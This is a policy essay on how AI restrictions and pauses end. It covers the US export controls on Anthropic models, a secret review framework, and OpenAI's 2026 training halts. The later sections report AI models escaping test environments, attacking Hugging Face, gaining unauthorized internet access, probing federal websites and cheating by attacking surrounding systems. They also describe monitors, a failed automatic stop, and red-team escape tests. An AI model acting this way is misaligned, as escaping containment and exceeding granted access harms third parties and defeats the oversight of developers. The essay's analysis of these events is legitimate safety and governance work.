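Lutnick used the permanent export control law of 2018. A congressional letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called this a significant new application of that authority. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this fits AI models poorly, because a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as release. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, so the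 courts had little chance to settle the matter.

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). This made the controls easy to impose quickly and easy to lift.

### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's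 Mythos* (2026)). He did not address Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
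- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had approved, although Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to offer it to anyone else. The company said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, so the ban does not fully explain the limited access, but before June Anthropic had chosen the partners itself.

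Some evidence supported the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the company's old and new safeguards extremely strong. However, the new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

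This is still weak evidence of a reviewed ending. All the published test results come from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale. Anthropic also found that several less capable models could do everything described in the Amazon report. If that is right, the controls did not keep a new ability from attackers, and they could be lifted even if the danger had not fallen. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but it has not published its own assessment or the test that Anthropic had to pass.

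In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. It also warned that banning every model with a comparable weakness would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

The ban lasted 18 days, but the commitments Anthropic made to end it have no known end date, and some cover models that did not exist yet. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute for government research. These promises may well make AI safer. They also mean that measuring the controls only by their length would miss most of their effect.

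### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

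ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes OpenAI's restriction as temporary, but OpenAI did not announce an end date. By 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, the government had cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI had received no order like the one to Anthropic, so its restriction was formally voluntary, but it had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the GPT-5.6 request as proof that the government was not just singling out Anthropic. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting policy, though they show that the government could delay a release without using any legal power.

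### The order of 2 June

The government already had the basis for a lasting policy when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that told officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners.

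Trump had been due to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order he later signed kept the review, and a commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* finds that the only major change was to shorten it from 90 days to 30.

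The 30-day limit applies to each review, but the order sets no date for ending the reviews or for deciding whether they are useful. A model's public release can also be delayed by more than 30 days, because the review comes before the release to partners. A company that spends 30 days on the review and another 30 with its partners would wait 60 days. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a rival could by then train an equally capable model with about a third less compute. The delay would give partners time to repair their software, but it wouldn't keep the capability rare for long.

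The order also rules out using its review system as authority for a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that reviewers could miss dangerous models if developers refuse to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order does not define a covered model, so the system's effectiveness depends in part on the definition officials choose.

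### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

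Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

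The refusal on 30 October covered all 30 records that officials had found, 60 pages in total. A list of the withheld records includes a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government may have good reason to hide how it tests models for cyberattacks, since attackers could learn from the details. It has less obvious reason to hide how long a review may last or how a company can challenge the result.

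Secrecy also makes it harder to predict what will happen to the system. Outsiders can't check whether the framework has a review date, whether officials follow it, or whether they have changed it, so they would have difficulty seeing it erode or expand.

There are signs that these limits are expanding. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it was sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request concerned the safety testing of models, not their sale. It remains unclear whether the framework itself bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

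The framework might also protect established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies got to read the framework while developers of open-source models were largely left out. A company that knows the rules can prepare for a review before it finishes training a model, while a newcomer may have to guess at them. But there is no evidence that the large companies asked for the secrecy. OpenAI objected to the approval process, and Anthropic asked for public rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

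### Is it a licensing system?

Critics argue that the government now licenses AI models in practice, whatever the order of 2 June says. Adam Conner makes the fullest case, in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created such a system. But the government removed Anthropic's models, limited and later cleared OpenAI's release, and wrote secret rules for future models. He concludes that the threat of another ban makes it hard for a company to refuse a voluntary review.

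Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party and has other reasons to criticise Trump, but critics elsewhere agree with him on this point. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order involuntary preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that the administration carries out case by case without clear rules.

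The administration denies this. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter who expect the government to decide which partners may use new models early through Gold Eagle, the programme it launched in July to find and repair software weaknesses. Both accounts could be partly true if companies choose when to release a model to the public but need the government's approval for which customers get it first.

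The system would be meaningfully voluntary if a company could release a covered model against the government's wishes and face no consequences, and such a release would be the best test. Anthropic's experience in June shows that cooperation did not protect a company from a ban, but it is not quite that test, because Anthropic had worked with the government on Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

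The arrangement has a weak legal basis. Just Security, another online law journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that no statute authorizes, and the order cites no such statute. An informal request is harder to challenge, however, because there is no official decision for a judge to overturn. A company might also prefer a 12-day delay to a year-long lawsuit.

Foreign competition is one reason the system might weaken. On 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that other countries would not follow American rules and that "this is how you lose the AI race". But the administration finished the framework two weeks later, which counts against the idea that a rival's progress quickly ends such a limit.

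It is too early to call the framework a ratchet, because models that can help with cyberattacks are still a serious concern. Trump ordered the framework ten days before the June ban, so it is not a remnant of that ban. The order was still in force in early December and will remain so unless a president revokes or replaces it.

Conner proposes that Congress replace this arrangement with a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Such a law would make the power more permanent but each use of it easier to end. At present, a president can revoke the order in a day, but a company has no clear way to contest a request made under it.

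### AI rules without an end date

The U.S. rule on AI chip exports, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, had no end date, and the government withdrew it before most of it took effect. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and countries such as China and Russia remained largely cut off.

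On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The new administration disliked the rule it had inherited and did not need anyone else's consent to drop it. It promised a replacement but had not settled what form it would take. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists the options, from stricter licensing worldwide to separate deals with individual countries.

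The rule would also have put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled exports. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this listing could have given Lutnick another way to control Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government withdrew the rule, and 13 months later it had to rely on a more doubtful reading of the law.

Biden's 2023 order on AI had no end date either, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's. The old rules did end, so this is not a ratchet in the usual sense. The government brought similar measures back when officials saw a new danger.

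The European Union postponed its rules instead of withdrawing them. Its 2024 AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Makers must, for example, manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products were to begin a year later.

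By 2025, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many companies were asking for a delay. The European Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than a set date for each group. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so in 2026 the EU moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The duties still have no end date, but they take effect 16 months later than planned for the first group and 12 months later for the second.

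In this case, the start date put pressure on the EU's lawmakers, much as an end date does elsewhere. They had to agree before August 2026, or the duties would have begun without the standards. The new dates create the same pressure again, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare. If lawmakers announce a compute cap years in advance, they could likewise postpone it before it restrains anyone.

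| Rule | Who could end or delay it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | The Garante | Suspended after four weeks |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The commerce secretary | Lifted after 18 days |
| Biden's order on AI | The president | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| Chip rule of January 2025 | The Commerce Department | Dropped after four months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Parliament and member states together | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
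| Order of June 2026 on voluntary review | The president | Still in place |

These cases show that a rule without an end date can be very short-lived, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, since most are in the table because somebody ended or delayed them. American controls on selling advanced chips to China have had no end date since 2022, and presidents of both parties have kept them in some form while changing the details. The AI Act's ban on certain uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, took effect on time in February 2025.

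The default matters most when it is hard to change, as it was for the two lawmakers in the earlier bargaining example. In four of the five cases that ended or changed, a single authority could act alone, so the lack of an end date did little to protect the rule. Changing the EU's duties required many more people to agree, and the duties were delayed but kept.

If a president limited AI training by executive order, a successor could cancel the limit on the first day in office, even if the order had no end date. Writing the limit into law would protect it better, but would also make it harder to lift once the danger had passed and slower to tighten when methods improve.

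## Pauses and limits that AI companies set themselves

When a company pauses its own work, it usually decides for itself when to resume, as the biologists did in 1975. Outsiders must rely largely on the company's account of what it stopped and why it started again.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory adopted the pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its plans, not making a commitment. Elon Musk signed the letter and started a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

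Companies have since stopped some of their work, but mostly after something went wrong with their own products.

### Amazon's halt on police face recognition

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd, Amazon barred police for a year from using Rekognition, its face recognition service. Researchers had found that the service misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service.

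Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year halt until further notice, without any published review. The halt was still in force in January 2024, when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the halt and pointed out that the service does many things besides comparing faces.

Amazon's largest rivals did not take the business. IBM had given up general-purpose face recognition two days before Amazon's announcement, and the day after it, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Specialist companies kept selling face recognition to police, and one of them, Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. That figure doesn't show whether Clearview won customers from Amazon, which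 never disclosed how many police departments used Rekognition. Only a few were publicly known.

The halt probably lasted because it cost Amazon little. It covered one use of one service, and Amazon earns most of its money elsewhere. A pause in training frontier models, by contrast, would affect the main product of a company like OpenAI.

### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to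 release.

A second problem came up before this work was finished. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model because of its cyber abilities.

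OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the two-week pause public on 18 August, after it had ended. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's statement does not mention any pause in pre-training.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The slowdown lasted two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run, and longer still for some of the experiments.

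OpenAI's conditions for resuming were loose. Before starting the large run, it wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and collect more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning they behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It did not publish a score or test that would determine when the run could start. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

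Some of the evidence could have counted against resuming. In one test, a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it instead of doing its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result while it was waiting to sell Astra. It began releasing the model in early September, according to Fortune (2026), and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

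The slowdown also left permanent changes. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and monitors all reinforcement learning on its stronger models, as well as any evaluation in which those models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. A company that must run such monitoring permanently gives up more than its two-week pause would suggest.

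### The September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, according to a timeline in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the French news site Le Recul. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person saw the alert three minutes later. But the session ran for another two and a half hours because the automatic stop failed and somebody had to end it by hand.

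OpenAI considered this incident much less serious than some of its earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had strengthened its security. The model got past controls that OpenAI had judged good enough to end the summer pause and resume training, so that judgment turned out to be too optimistic.

This halt was broader, covering all training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and any use of those models with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the halt as 11 days, counting from the incident.

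ChatGPT and OpenAI's other released products appear to have kept running during the halt. On 29 September, four days after announcing it, OpenAI published the safety documentation for a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its annual developer conference. Le Recul compares the halt to closing a factory while leaving its shop open. A company can keep selling models it has already trained, so a short halt in training need not reduce its sales.

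OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and the company itself again judged whether it had met that condition. To check its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training restarted. This was a real test, since it found problems, but the public learned of it and of the end of the halt only on 23 October.

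The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a trial review of part of OpenAI's system earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to Reuters, the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI had needed their confirmation before resuming, the halt would have come much closer to having a reviewed ending.

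OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that replaced the halt. It divides the safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves between stages. Models train without a live internet connection, and monitoring is supposed to stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and its output must end within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, stopping the session had taken hours.

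During the halt, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for later training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that a safety case for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in these industries. If the requirement became binding, training would stop by default until someone had made the case for continuing. The strength of the rule would depend on who could reject a weak case.

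### Promises to pause

OpenAI's August slowdown resulted partly from a written promise. Once a model reaches the critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the safeguards this policy required. Other developers have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

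But the companies that write these policies can revise them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

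The reasoning is that a company adds little danger by releasing something criminals can already get elsewhere. But every company can reason this way. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards, and each adds a 2 percent yearly chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they create a yearly chance of almost 10 percent. The promise of a public announcement helps, because critics can at least dispute the company's reasons.

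There is no sign that OpenAI used this clause in 2026, and in August it tightened its requirements. That month it also began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though in a May document on its legal obligations it had called the framework the foundation of its approach. The July incident had shown that the old policy gave too little weight to dangers inside the company, so OpenAI had good reason to change it. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to see whether the new one is stricter on every point.

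Anthropic's promise was firmer at first. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A later version added a clause about competitors much like OpenAI's.

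In May 2025, just over a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a higher security standard, Anthropic also narrowed that standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Critics objected to the timing. The change may have been reasonable, since defending against one's own expert staff is very difficult, but a company has an obvious interest in deciding that a requirement is too hard as the deadline approaches.

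In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The third version of its safety policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and a public plan for safety work. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

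Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also found that it could not put some of the original safeguards in place without help from governments. The argument against stopping alone depends on how much good a developer does by staying at the frontier. If its newest models mainly push competitors to go faster, pausing could reduce the danger even if nobody else stopped.

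Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm. That concern applies to any promise that leaves the decision to a company's general judgment, because it is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise to weigh the risks than breaking a fixed rule.

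Nine months after dropping the promise, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model. The company was able to delay without a commitment, and to abandon the one it had made earlier. A written promise may still matter most inside a company, where staff can point to it when executives want to move faster, though outsiders rarely see those arguments.

### Did competition punish the companies that paused?

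No major rival appears to have announced a matching halt in August or September. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and Anthropic's own delay came in November. This could mean one company's pause makes the next one easier. But Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their AI systems carried out attacks without instructions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), so a second pause might have followed even without the first.

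OpenAI reports that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not published an estimate of either cost. OpenAI is also not a neutral source. It made the second statement while asking for shared rules requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, and a high cost makes that request more persuasive. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it.

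The public record suggests the loss was small. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners in late June, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of that month. It might have released them sooner without the pauses, but a company that made three releases in about 14 weeks has probably not fallen far behind. If OpenAI had carried on as before, the incidents could also have driven away customers and invited regulation, so pausing may have been good for business.

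In August Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Together, these positions suggest that OpenAI thinks it can withstand short pauses alone but that competition makes an agreement necessary for longer ones.

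A simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose a company stops improving its models while better methods elsewhere keep reducing the compute needed to match them. The table assumes that this compute falls threefold or tenfold a year, the rates used in the earlier models of a compute cap. The six-week row matches Lifland's estimate of Anthropic's delay.

| Length of pause | Less compute needed to match the paused company, threefold rate | Tenfold rate |
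|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 3% | 7% |
| Six weeks | 12% | 23% |
| One year | 67% | 90% |
| Two years | 89% | 99% |

In an 11-day pause, a company with a six-month lead over a rival would lose only about 6 percent of that lead. In a year-long pause, it would lose the whole lead if the rival continued at its old speed, and it might also lose staff, investors and customers. The table leaves out those further losses and any research the company continued during its pause, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference in scale.

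Rivals also had no time to respond to the September halt. In 11 days, they could not plan and train a new frontier model or persuade many large customers to switch. A year would give them time for both. Because OpenAI never had to keep its promise while a competitor pulled ahead, the halt's success doesn't show whether a pause of one or two years would survive that pressure.

OpenAI also knew roughly what it had to do in September, which was to find and repair flaws in its own computer systems. Its engineers could finish that work in days and then test it. People who propose a pause of a year or two usually want time for safety research. No one knows how long that research would take, and a company could not finish it by assigning more engineers to a list of repairs.

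The halt is better evidence about interruptions, since it shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice and restart it within two weeks while keeping its products on sale. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Another halt would be most informative if it lasted several months, continued through at least one major release by a competitor, and began with OpenAI publishing its conditions for resuming.
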